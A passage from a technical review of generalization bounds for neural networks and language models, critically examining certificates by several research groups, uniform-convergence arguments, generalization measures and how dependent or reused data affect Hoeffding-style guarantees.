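Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, also leave the language model's weights unchanged. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites the activity of one hidden layer as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. They collect the features that appear on a calibration sample into a pool, then bound the loss by counting possible pools instead of possible weights.

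One evaluation covered GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma-2B on 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens from C4, a collection of web text, at 95% confidence. With 6,250 calibration sequences, the certified losses were 14.84 bits for GPT-2 and 13.60 bits for Gemma, compared with 15.62 and 17.97 bits for guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. With 1,000 calibration sequences, Gemma's bound rose to 15.42 bits, still better than guessing, but GPT-2's rose to 20.11. That happened because 33% of GPT-2's inputs used a feature missing from the calibration sample, and the bound counts each such input at the largest possible loss.

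In a separate breakdown of GPT-2's bound, which totals 14.86 bits, the terms were:

- 7.35 bits for the loss of the model when it runs on the pool's features;
- 0.22 bits for the difference between that model and the original;
- 0.23 bits for inputs that need other features;
- 6.96 bits for the number of possible pools;
- about 0.1 bits for sampling error in the measured difference.

The fourth term is large mostly because the bound uses (em/P)^P as an upper limit on the number of ways to choose P features from m, which is very loose when P is close to m. GPT-2's pool contains 24,390 of the 24,576 features, so choosing it amounts to choosing the 186 features to leave out. Counting those choices directly reduces the term to about 1.5 bits and the certificate to about 9.4. The same correction reduces Gemma's certificate to about 9.3.

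Even this smaller term is unnecessary if the pool comes from separate calibration sequences, because the pool then doesn't depend on the evaluation sample. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality to the frozen model would give a tighter bound. From their figures, that bound would be at most about 7.9 bits for GPT-2 and 7.1 for Gemma.

They argue that their bound explains generalization through the small number of features a model uses. The measurements do not support that well, since the pools contain 99% of GPT-2's dictionary and 98% of Gemma's. They also find Gemma easier to certify despite its greater size, but its dictionary has 16,384 features to GPT-2's 24,576, which by itself lowers the counting term.

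The certificate covers the original weights, but with their predictions mixed equally with a uniform distribution (α = 0.5), which can add up to one bit to the loss. It is also doubtful that the sample is independent of the models. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal chose C4 to represent the models' training text, and Gemma may have trained on some of the same pages. If it did, neither their bound nor Hoeffding's inequality holds for Gemma on this sample.

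### Small changes to a pretrained model

With a pretrained model, the complexity term in the bound counts only the change made to the model, and the smallest change is a prompt. In the hate-speech experiment of Madras and colleagues, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a certified error rate of 46.8% and a test error of 11.2%. A language model that had read a short description of the task gave this prompt a probability of e^(−17.4), equivalent to a 25-bit file. When the search optimized only for accuracy, it found a prompt of about 120 bits. That prompt had the lowest error on the examples used for the search (8.7%), but its test error was 14.1% and its certified error rate was 163%.

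Madras and colleagues report 46.8% for this prompt, but their printed formula gives 61% with 160 examples. Their figure follows only if the last term loses a factor of 2. Inverting the KL form of the PAC-Bayes bound gives 37%, which is tighter than either and valid if the sample size is fixed in advance. But the search tested promising prompts on more examples than others, so the sample size depended on the results, and none of these formulas allows for that.

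The certificate covers exactly what a user would deploy, the unchanged model plus the chosen prompt. But the comments come from a public dataset that predates the model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the model may have seen them. A test with 160 fresh comments and 18 errors gives a limit of about 15% on the error rate at the same 90% confidence. With thousands of examples, a certificate can be much closer to the test error. Madras and colleagues report that Victor Akinwande and colleagues came within a few points of the test error in 2023, for prompts to an image classifier.

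Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certify a larger change. This kind of training rewards a model whenever a program confirms that its answer is right, for example by running tests on code. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion weights, separately on four kinds of task, with 438,908 to 2.5 million problems each.

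A direct LoRA update was far too large for a useful certificate, so it was compressed in stages. A large update, the teacher, was trained with rewards, and then a much smaller one, the student, was trained to match the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own answers. The student changes the model at 249 places, with 16 numbers at each, and these 3,984 numbers were rounded to five levels. The resulting files are between 3,426 and 7,987 bits long, less than a kilobyte. Without the teacher, the certified accuracies were 15% lower on average.

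The model picks its tokens at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. To account for this, Zhu and colleagues add random Gumbel noise to every token's score and choose the token with the highest total, which gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The noise is then another input that does not depend on the network, so Hoeffding's inequality covers both the problems and the noise. They measured accuracy on 4,096 training problems, with 64 sampled answers to each.

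The certified accuracies, at 95% confidence, were 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The formula and file lengths give margins of 10.9 points for mathematics, 8.3 for general knowledge, 7.7 for programming and 6.0 for database queries, where the sample was largest. These are the tightest training-set certificates so far for models of this size. Unlike the compressed GPT-2, the student is usable, but it keeps only 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, and the certificate does not cover the teacher.

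A test set would again be more efficient. If Zhu and colleagues had kept 4,096 mathematics problems out of training, less than 1% of the total, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a margin of 1.9 points for the teacher itself. Their margin includes 2.2 points just from measuring the student's accuracy on a random subset of the training problems instead of on all of them.

The certificate also requires Qwen3.5-4B to be independent of the problems. Many come from public collections older than the model, including the general-knowledge benchmarks MMLU and ARC. Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the model saw them during pretraining. If it did, the certificate fails, and the measured accuracy may overstate accuracy on new problems. Using problems written after the model's release would avoid this.

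### What a certificate from the training data adds

In every case above, a labelled test set gives a tighter limit, usually for a better network. A training-set certificate avoids setting aside labelled examples for testing, but this saving is negligible with hundreds of thousands of examples. It would matter with 160 examples, but there the certificate was three times the test-set limit.

A better argument for these certificates is that they still hold when someone trains a thousand versions, looks at all the results and keeps the best, as long as the file or prior accounts for the choice. A single-use test set does not allow this.

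Certificates also provide some evidence about why a network does well. The update for mathematics has 7,726 bits, or about 0.017 bits for each of the 456,285 training problems, which is too few to store their answers. If the base model had not seen the problems, the student's improvement must therefore come from something that also works on new problems. A test set would confirm the improvement but not explain it. However, this explanation applies only to the network in the file, which for GPT-2 is much worse than the model people use.

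The table lists the main certificates. The test-set column shows the limit that a plain test would give for the ordinary network, with the number of fresh labelled examples in brackets. In the first row, this limit is for the random network instead.

| Certificate | Network and data | Sample | Certified | Measured | Plain test set | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Fully connected, two-class MNIST | 55,000 | error ≤ 16–22% | about 3% | under 4% (55,000) | random network |
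| Zhou and colleagues | MobileNet, ImageNet | 1.28 million | error ≤ 96.5% | about 30% uncompressed | about 30% (50,000) | compressed network |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | Compressed network, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | error ≤ 58.2% | about 6% for an ordinary ResNet18 | about 6% (10,000) | compressed network |
| Lotfi and colleagues, language models | GPT-2 Small, OpenWebText | full training set, loss measured on 10,000 documents | ≤ 12.12 bits | 10.53 compressed, 4.35 ordinary | 4.6 bits (10,000) | compressed, smoothed model |
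| Bazinet and colleagues | Convolutional network, MNIST | 43,200 labelled, 10,800 unlabelled | error ≤ 1.79% | 0.50% | 0.68% (10,800) | original network |
| Bazinet and colleagues | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 36,000 labelled, 9,000 unlabelled | error ≤ 17.36% | 5.84% | 6.4% (9,000) | original network |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | GPT-2 Small, C4 | 70,000 sequences | ≤ 14.84 bits | at most 7.8 bits | 7.9 bits (70,000) | original weights, half-uniform predictions |
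| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | Gemma-2B, C4 | 70,000 sequences | ≤ 13.60 bits | at most 7.0 bits | 7.1 bits (70,000) | original weights, half-uniform predictions |
| Madras and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash with a prompt, hate speech | 160 | error ≤ 46.8% | 11.2% | 15% (160) | model and prompt as deployed |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B, mathematics | 456,285 | 10.9 points below measured accuracy | student's accuracy | 1.9 points below the teacher's (4,096) | compressed student |
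| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B, database queries | 2.5 million | 6.0 points below measured accuracy | student's accuracy | 1.9 points below the teacher's (4,096) | compressed student |

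## Why bounds for deep networks stay loose

Bounds on the gap between a trained network's empirical and population loss are loose for several reasons, and their effects multiply. We can find the largest source of looseness by replacing one ingredient of the bound at a time with a tighter one and calculating how much less data the same guarantee then needs.

### An audit on 60,000 examples

Suppose a network sorts MNIST digits into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. It has 784 inputs, 512 hidden units and one output, for a total of 402,433 parameters. It makes no errors on its 60,000 training images and misclassifies 2% of new ones. We want to know how many training examples a bound would need to certify that 2% error rate at δ = 0.05.

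1. Loss range. Start with the union bound over 32-bit weights, applied to cross-entropy with probabilities clamped at 0.0001. The range is 9.21, and a tolerance of 0.02 takes about 950 billion examples. The zero–one loss takes 11.2 billion, 85 times fewer. The fair saving is nearer 44 times, because guessing costs 0.69 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second.

2. Ignored variance. Hoeffding's inequality allows for a variance of 1/4, but this network made no errors. With the exact probability of a clean sample, the requirement falls to 442 million examples, 25 times fewer. The saving depends on the target and would be only about 5 times for a certified error rate of 10%.

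3. Size of the class. The union bound charges for every setting of the weights, which comes to 149 nats per training image. Yet 60,000 images have only 2^60,000 possible labellings, and that is 0.69 nats per image. Counting weight settings instead of labellings therefore wastes a factor of 215.

4. Worst-case data. A charge of 0.69 nats per image gives a limit of 1 − e^(−0.69), or 50%, the same as guessing. Certifying 2% requires a charge of 0.0202 nats per image, 34 times less. A bound that treats all labellings alike cannot get there, because it also has to cover labels produced by coin tosses.

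5. Constants. Counting labellings of the sample alone is not a valid proof, and the classical proof by Vapnik and Chervonenkis brings in a second sample. It also has 1/8 in the exponent where Hoeffding's inequality has 2. Together these changes multiply the required data by 32.

The size of the class contributes the largest factor, 215, and together with the allowance for worst-case data it accounts for a factor of about 7,400. On the 60,000 images available, the first two repairs achieve nothing useful. The tolerance is still 8.6 after the first, and the limit on the error rate is 100% to more than 60 decimal places after the second. The order of the repairs matters, though, because variance has a large effect once the class term is small. For example, the exact probability would certify an error rate of 2% for a network with a description of about 1,720 bits, but Hoeffding's inequality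 would certify that rate only if the description had at most 53 bits.

With 1,200 errors on 60,000 fresh images, the upper bound on the true error rate is 2.5% from Hoeffding's inequality and 2.1% from the exact binomial formula. Nearly all the looseness in bounds for deep networks comes from using the same data to choose the network and evaluate it. Dziugaite and Roy's random network had a complexity term of 5,100 nats for 55,000 images, or about 0.09 nats per image, which is within a factor of five of the target. It achieved this by giving up most of the precision of its weights.

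### Norms and margins in place of parameter counts

Another way to shrink the class is to limit the size of the weights rather than their number. Consider linear classifiers whose weight vector has length at most Λ, on inputs of length at most R. The weight vector that best matches random signs s₁, …, sₙ points along the sum of the sᵢxᵢ, and its correlation with the signs is Λ/n times the length of that sum. The cross terms average to zero, so the expected squared length of the sum is at most nR², and its expected length is at most R√n. The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most ΛR/√n, which does not depend on the number of weights.

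Multiplying all the weights by ten increases their norm but changes no prediction, so norm-based bounds divide the norm by a margin threshold γ. An example's margin is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest other score. The empirical term in these bounds counts every training example with a margin below γ as an error.

In a deep network, each layer can stretch its input by a factor up to its spectral norm, and the factors multiply. For q layers of width h, one well-known bound on the gap has the form

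R · q · √h · (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_q) · t / (γ√n),

up to constants and logarithms. Here s_k is the spectral norm of layer k, and t measures how far the layers moved from their random starting weights, relative to their spectral norms. With five layers of 1,024 units, spectral norms of 2, R = 10, γ = 10, t = 1 and 60,000 examples, the formula gives about 21, on a scale where 1 is already vacuous.

A large bound might be tolerable if it shrank as the number of training examples n grew. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this on MNIST. They trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), while the distance from the starting weights grew at least like n^0.4 and the product of spectral norms grew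 in proportion to n. Two published bounds that depend on these quantities grew like n^0.68. At these rates, ten times the data cuts the test error to 37% of its value and makes the bounds nearly five times larger. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, but a parameter-counting bound, however large, shrinks with n in every setting.

The newest bounds still grow with width. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* turns a PAC-Bayes bound for a random network into one for the network at the centre of the distribution, adding a term that depends on how sensitive the outputs are to changes in the weights. It compares this bound with an earlier margin bound by Biggs and Guedj on MNIST networks with one hidden layer. The exponents below come from fitting each quantity to a power of the width.

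| Quantity | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin bound | 0.759 | 0.457 |
| New bound | 0.274 | 0.378 |
| Test error | −0.045 | −0.107 |

At the lower learning rate, doubling the width raises the margin bound by 69% and the new bound by 21%, while the test error falls by 3%. The new bound is an improvement, but it still moves in the wrong direction. Part of the growth comes from the length of the weight vector. In a separate fit with the other settings fixed, removing that factor from the sensitivity term reduced the term's exponent from 0.232 to 0.110.

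Both bounds equal 1 at the real sample size, so the width experiment compares them at a hypothetical sample size of 10¹¹, more than a million times the size of MNIST's training set. It also replaces worst-case quantities with the largest values observed during training, which makes the new bound look tighter than it is.

### A classifier that no uniform bound can certify

Nagarajan and Kolter then argued that better norms will not solve the problem, which comes from uniform convergence itself. Their main example is a linear classifier whose inputs have two parts. The short part, x₁ = 2y·u, carries the label y, where y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The long part, x₂, is noise in D dimensions. Each coordinate is normal with mean 0 and variance 32/D, so the squared length of x₂ is close to 32.

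Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step that increases the product of y and the score on every example. The learned weights are w₁ = 2n·u and w₂ = y₁x₂⁽¹⁾ + … + yₙx₂⁽ⁿ⁾, the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. For D = 1,024n, the scores are as follows.

- On a new example, the first part contributes 4y. The second contributes random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the classifier errs about 0.003% of the time.
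- On a training example, w₂ contains that example's own noise vector, which adds about 32y. The score is about 36y, and the classifier is right.
- On a training example with the sign of its noise part reversed, the same term subtracts 32y. The score is about −28y, and the classifier is wrong.

Let S be the training sample and S′ the same sample with the sign of every noise part flipped. The classifier trained on S labels almost all new examples correctly but gets every example in S′ wrong. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution symmetric around zero, so S′ is exactly as probable a sample as S.

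A two-sided uniform bound excludes a set of samples with total probability at most δ. On every other sample, it guarantees that the empirical and population losses agree within ε for every classifier in the class. The smallest possible class contains only the classifiers that training produces from these remaining samples. A random sample S and its mirror image S′ are each excluded with probability at most δ, so if δ is at most 1/4, both remain with probability at least 1/2. The classifier trained on S is then in the class, and its empirical loss on S′ differs from its population loss by almost 1. So ε must be almost 1, although the gap between the classifier's loss on S and its population loss is almost 0.

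Excluding the bad samples does not help, because every sample is bad for the classifier trained on its mirror image. The bound would have to exclude one sample from each pair, which is half of all samples.

The norm bound fails here because it doesn't shrink as n grows. The weight vector has length Λ of about 6√n, the inputs have length R of about 5.7 and the training margin γ is about 36, so ΛR/(γ√n) is about 0.94 at every n.

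Nagarajan and Kolter drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell them apart. With 4,000 to 65,000 examples, the test error fell roughly like 1/√n. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which gives a sample with the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified all of these points. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that gradient training finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny distortions near the training points. The distortions hardly affect new examples, but a uniform bound has to account for them.

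In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, the misleading sample makes the classifier look worse than it is, which does no harm to someone who only wants an upper limit on the population loss. A purely one-sided uniform bound would avoid this problem, but they know of no existing tool that gives one, and they show that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in these examples. Their argument does not cover training with explicit regularization such as weight decay. It also does not contradict the classical theorem that learnability requires uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that this theorem leaves open whether uniform convergence can explain why one training method generalizes on one distribution.

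### Two replies

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that the bound can apply to a different predictor. Let Q be a surrogate for the trained network ĥ. On average over samples, the gap splits into three parts:

E[L(ĥ) − L_n(ĥ)] = E[L(ĥ) − L(Q)] + E[L(Q) − L_n(Q)] + E[L_n(Q) − L_n(ĥ)].

Uniform convergence bounds only the middle part. Constructing the surrogate by discarding some of the training data and averaging over what it might have been makes the first part exactly zero.

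They illustrate this with strings of bits, labelled by whether at most half of the bits are ones. The learned classifier follows the true rule except on the complement of each training string, the string with every bit reversed, where it gives the wrong answer. With 100 bits and 60,000 examples, it errs on at most 60,000 of the 2^100 strings, but these include the complement of every training string, so ordinary uniform convergence fails. The surrogate redraws the first few bits of each training string at random for every prediction. Redrawing 30 of the 100 bits is enough for their theorem to limit the average gap of the original classifier to 0.08%.

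The example proves that the approach can work, but it is a poor model of deep learning because the method requires knowing the answer in advance. The other case is linear regression with more weights than examples, where the surrogate is the fit to the same data without label noise. That surrogate is unavailable in practice because computing it requires knowing the noise.

A second reply keeps the trained predictor and shrinks the class in a way that depends on the sample. The classifier trained on S fails on S′, so it does not belong to the set of predictors that fit S′ perfectly. A bound that covers only predictors with zero training error therefore never has to deal with that pair. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved such a bound for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. For every weight vector that fits the sample exactly and has length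 at most Λ, the population loss is at most

(1 + γ) · Λ² · T / n,

where T is the expected squared length of an input and γ here is a correction that vanishes as n grows. The shortest perfect fit has length of about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T), where w* is the true weight vector and σ² the variance of the label noise. Substituting this for Λ gives a limit of about (σ + ‖w*‖√(T/n))², which approaches σ², the best possible loss, when T is small compared with n. (The full theorem can set aside a few dominant input directions, which makes the condition easier to meet.)

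Constants matter in this setting because the training loss is zero and the population loss is σ², so the gap equals the population loss. A bound with an extra factor of 2 therefore cannot show that the predictor is nearly optimal. Koehler and colleagues reduce the leading factor to 1, but they assume Gaussian inputs and leave other distributions open.

Nagarajan and Kolter's exact claim, that no two-sided bound over the trained predictors works in their examples, still holds. The replies show that this does not rule out uniform convergence as one step in a longer proof, but they have produced little for deep networks so far. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that the replies need either a surrogate predictor or a restricted problem.

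### Measures that rank networks

A loose bound could still be informative if it were larger for networks that generalize worse. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested about 40 measures for this property in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They varied seven settings, such as depth, width, batch size and dropout, over three values each, and trained the resulting 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to about the same training loss. They then compared each measure's ranking of the networks with their ranking by actual generalization gap. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

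Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that a measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. The second column averages τ over groups of networks that differ in only one setting, so a measure cannot score well just by tracking depth.

| Measure | Overall τ | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Bound with product of spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
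| VC-dimension bound | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The spectral bound ranked about 77% of pairs in the wrong order, which was worse than counting weights. According to Zhao's book, norms often track test error better than parameter count does. Here that was true of the path norm, which sums the products of weights along every path from input to output, but not of the norms in the best-known bounds. The best measure was sharpness, which is how small a change to the weights can raise the training error to 10%. It is closely related to the flat regions that make PAC-Bayes bounds small.

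These are correlations within one family of image classifiers, and a training setting can affect sharpness while improving generalization for some other reason. A measure can also rank networks well and still give a bound far above 100%.

### Why no blind measure can be tight everywhere

None of the measures was reliable across all the networks. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) that this is unavoidable for any measure computed only from the training sample, the trained network and the class it came from.

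Suppose the class has VC dimension d and the sample has at most d/2 examples. Put equal probability on d inputs that the class can label in every way. Someone presents a sample and a network h that fits it, and there are two possible stories behind them:

- The true labelling rule is h itself, and the training method happens to favour h. The population loss is 0.
- The true rule is a random one, and the training method picked h arbitrarily from everything that fits the sample. At least (d − n)/d of the inputs are not in the sample, and h is wrong on about half of those, so the population loss is about (d − n)/(2d) or more.

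The sample and the network are the same in both scenarios, so in at least one of them any estimate is off by at least half the difference between their population losses. This minimum error is (d − n)/(4d), which equals 1/8 when n = d/2 and approaches 1/4 as the network grows with n fixed. The failure affects about half the combinations of training method and labelling rule that the proof considers, so it is not limited to a few unusual cases.

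Knowing the training method helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues show that if a method learns some set of rules well, its loss must be hard to estimate on other rules. In one of their cases, with 11 possible labels, the trained predictor is either perfect or wrong on 10 of every 11 inputs. For the methods they study, any estimate of the loss is off by about 0.45 at least 40% of the time.

Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that people can dispute how far their theorems apply. The main objection, which is a good one, is that a bound can be useful for one network on one dataset without being tight for every distribution. For example, a compression certificate is valid for every distribution, but it is tight when the labels suit the code and vacuous when they are random. The theorem implies that any such bound must be loose for some distributions. Gastpar and colleagues therefore recommend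 that every new bound state the distributions or training methods for which it is supposed to be tight.

### Does existing theory explain deep learning?

Wilson answers yes, because PAC-Bayes and code-length bounds differ between real and random labels, as Zhang and colleagues demanded of any good measure.

Wilson's simplest illustration is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each coefficient. It can fit pure noise exactly, but it fits a straight line when the data lie on one. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias and thinks large networks have one too. Enlarging a network that can already fit the data adds more flat solutions, which are easier to compress. By this account, test error can fall again as networks grow past the size needed for a perfect fit.

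The review *Deep learning* (2021) holds that "a fundamentally new principle appears to be at work". Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) raise a more specific objection in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, where they prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best achievable guarantee depends only on how much prior probability lies on networks at each level of empirical loss. The network's structure and training have no other influence on the guarantee.

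A small example shows how the prior affects the bound. Suppose there are 500 examples and two predictors, one that makes no errors on the sample and one that is wrong half the time. A prior that weights them equally gives an error bound of 0.062. A prior that puts all its weight on a third predictor, with an error rate of 10%, gives a weaker bound of 0.155. A prior can therefore have a high average error and still give a good bound, as long as it puts enough weight on a good predictor.

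For the MNIST network in the audit, certifying 2% error from 60,000 examples requires a prior that gives networks with no training errors a total probability of at least about 10^(−522). That is far larger than 10^(−18,062), the probability of guessing all the labels correctly by tossing coins. Given such a prior, the theory provides a guarantee, but it doesn't explain why random weights in a particular architecture should favour the correct labels of handwritten digits so strongly, which is much of what people want to know.

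The evidence from computed bounds is also weaker than Wilson suggests. He cites a certified error rate of 16.6% on CIFAR-10, but that bound relied on a starting network trained on part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues observe that such bounds roughly match the guarantee that a test on the remaining data would give. Wilson also says that bounds can tighten as networks grow, but for language models the improvement has so far been slight.

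Wilson is right that large networks do not contradict learning theory, and the claim that deep learning made the old theory obsolete was too strong. But the framework he defends assumes the decisive fact, that real data suit the network's inductive bias, without explaining it. He agrees that it is still an open question why larger models have a stronger bias toward simple solutions.

### Bounds built from one network or its data

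*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) tries to supply that input with a bound that depends on the model's largest loss and on how concentrated the data distribution is. If every example is the same, the gap is zero. Photographs almost never repeat exactly, so concentration helps little unless the bound can treat similar photographs as the same.

*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux and Marcus, 2026) reviews bounds that restrict the class to the region of weights that training visits. This region depends on the sample, so many of these bounds add a term to account for that dependence. Some measure the region's complexity by the shape of the training path, such as its fractal dimension. The most recent bounds replace the added term with an assumption that training is stable, which roughly means that changing one example changes the outcome little. Stability is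 a reasonable assumption for some methods, but it still has to be established for the network in question.

Li and Xu's bound for fully connected networks uses the features that the trained network has learned. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Li and Xu limit the gap by

One bound on the gap between empirical and population loss has the form √( (1/n) · Σ (width of layer k + width of the layer before it) · (effective dimension of the features entering layer k) ), where n is the number of samples and the sum runs over the layers k.

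The effective dimension counts the directions in which the features vary, ignoring those with very little variation. In experiments, it fell as networks grew, and most layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had an effective dimension near zero. A bound based on it can therefore shrink as networks grow, which the norm-based bounds failed to do.

The formula is still far from giving a certificate for the MNIST network, whose two layers have width sums of 1,296 and 513. If both effective dimensions and the unknown constant were 1, the bound would be 17 percentage points with 60,000 examples. If the images varied in 50 effective directions, the first layer alone would push the bound above 100 percentage points. A bound of 2 percentage points would require effective dimensions of about 0.013 in both layers, because the square-root form again does not account for the network making no training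 errors.

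## Dependent examples, reused test sets and shifted data

Hoeffding's bound can be wrong, not just loose, when the examples depend on each other, when people pick networks by their test scores, or when the data in use differ from the test data. The error usually makes the network look better than it is.

### What counts as one example

Suppose we want to estimate the next-token error rate of a fixed language model from 100 web pages of 1,000 tokens each. Putting n = 100,000 into the formula gives a tolerance of 0.0043 at δ = 0.05. But the tokens on a page share a language, a topic and an author, so a model that handles one of these badly will get many of the page's tokens wrong. Only the pages are independent, so n is 100 and the tolerance is 0.136.

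The actual sampling error usually lies between that of 100,000 independent tokens and that of 100 independent pages. With 1,000 tokens per page, the variance of the average is 1 + 999ρ times its value for independent tokens, where ρ is the correlation between the errors on two tokens from the same page. Even a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the variance by about 11, so the 100,000 tokens give the same variance as about 9,100 independent ones.

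We can avoid estimating ρ by averaging the loss within each page and treating the page averages as the sample, since they are independent and have the same range as the original loss. An empirical Bernstein interval, which adapts to the variance, then recovers much of the lost precision. With 10,000 pages whose averages have a standard deviation of 0.05, its tolerance is 0.0022, compared with 0.0136 for Hoeffding. The population loss is now an average over pages, so a short page counts as much as a long one.

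The choice of unit matters even more for a network judged on its training data. Suppose a corpus of nine billion tokens, about the size of OpenWebText, consists of nine million documents of 1,000 tokens. At a tolerance of 0.1, a compression bound with documents as the examples allows a compressed network of about 260,000 bits. If tokens could count as examples, it would allow 260 million bits.

In their work on document-level certificates, Lotfi and colleagues also consider cutting the corpus into fixed-length sequences and drawing sequences at random. These draws are independent, but the population is now the corpus itself, so the guarantee covers only the average over that corpus. They add that independence depends on how the items are drawn, not on how similar the items are. Separate draws from a source full of near-identical spam are still independent.

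Examples are not independent when one draw brings in several of them, as with a burst of photographs or a crawler that saves ten copies of a page. A thousand photographs in 100 bursts of ten have a tolerance of 0.136 instead of 0.043, because only the bursts are independent. Removing duplicates helps, but it changes the population to one of distinct items. If users keep sending the same few photographs, the error rate they experience can differ from the error rate on distinct photographs.

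Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. For their certificates of models trained on verifiable rewards, Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on 4,096 problems with 64 sampled answers each. Treating all 262,144 answers as independent would give a tolerance of 0.3 points, but only the problems are independent, which gives 2.1. Their bound allows for the randomness of the answers by multiplying the complexity term by 1 + 1/√64, or 1.125. That factor seems unnecessary, because Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the average reward over the 64 answers to each problem. These averages are bounded and independent across problems, and their expected value is the population reward. Dropping the factor would reduce the margin for mathematics from 10.9 points to about 9.9.

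### Counting tokens after all

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality replaces independence with a weaker condition. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be quantities that arrive in order. Given everything that came earlier, each has an expected value of zero and lies in an interval of width B. The running total of such quantities is a martingale, like the winnings of a gambler who plays only fair games but may choose each game after seeing the previous results. The inequality is

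P( (Z₁ + … + Zₙ)/n ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²/B²),

the same bound as for independent examples. Only one step of the proof changes. Instead of factoring the expected value of exp(λ(Z₁ + … + Zₙ)) all at once, we hold the first n − 1 quantities fixed. Hoeffding's lemma limits the remaining factor to exp(λ²B²/8), whatever happened earlier. We take that factor out and repeat with n − 1. Hoeffding observed in 1963 that his argument extends this way, and Kazuoki Azuma published his version in 1967.

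*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) applies this to text. For a fixed model, the difference between the expected loss on the next token given the preceding text and the loss on the actual next token has an expected value of zero given that text, however strongly the tokens depend on each other. The bound with a penalty for the length of each model's file then takes the same form as for independent examples, with the number of tokens as the sample size. It holds for all models at once and limits the expected next-token loss given each context, averaged over contexts.

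A bound that counts tokens instead of documents remains useful for much larger model files. Meta's LLaMA 2 with seven billion weights, stored at 2 bits each, takes about 14 billion bits. On Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, a file of that size adds 6.4 percentage points to the bound on the error rate. If Amber's documents averaged 1,000 tokens and the bound counted documents, the same file would add 200 points. The table gives some of the token-based bounds, all for models whose weights were rounded but whose training was otherwise unchanged.

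| Model | Text | Certified loss (bits per token) | Certified next-token error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | OpenWebText | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 774 million weights | OpenWebText | 10.47 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion weights | Amber | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion weights | Amber | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion weights | Amber | 6.39 | 58.3% |

Uniform guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits on the first two rows and 14.97 on the others. Unlike the compressed GPT-2 of the document-level certificates, these models write fluent text. The larger model in each family has the weaker certificate, because its larger file adds more to the bound than its lower loss removes. Lotfi and colleagues do not know what LLaMA 2 trained on, but the certificate holds even if it trained on Amber, because the file describes the whole model and the union bound therefore covers it.

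The certificate bounds the average loss over the contexts in the sample if each next token were redrawn from the source. It does not cover new contexts. Suppose half of a source's documents are English and half French, and a fixed model predicts English well and French badly. If the sample is one English book of 100,000 tokens, the token-level bound is valid and tight but does not reflect the model's high loss on French. Redrawing also fails to expose memorisation when a context allows only one continuation, as in a famous quotation. The redrawn token is the same, so a model that memorised the quotation keeps its low loss.

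Lotfi and colleagues reply that next tokens are often hard to predict even in a fixed context, so memorising the sample isn't enough. They also estimate the certified quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes and find that, on other tasks, it has a 97.9% correlation with accuracy and a 99.1% correlation with perplexity, another measure of prediction error. The first argument is sound. The correlations are weak support, because the results on other tasks cover only four model sizes, and nearly any two measures that improve with size would correlate that strongly.

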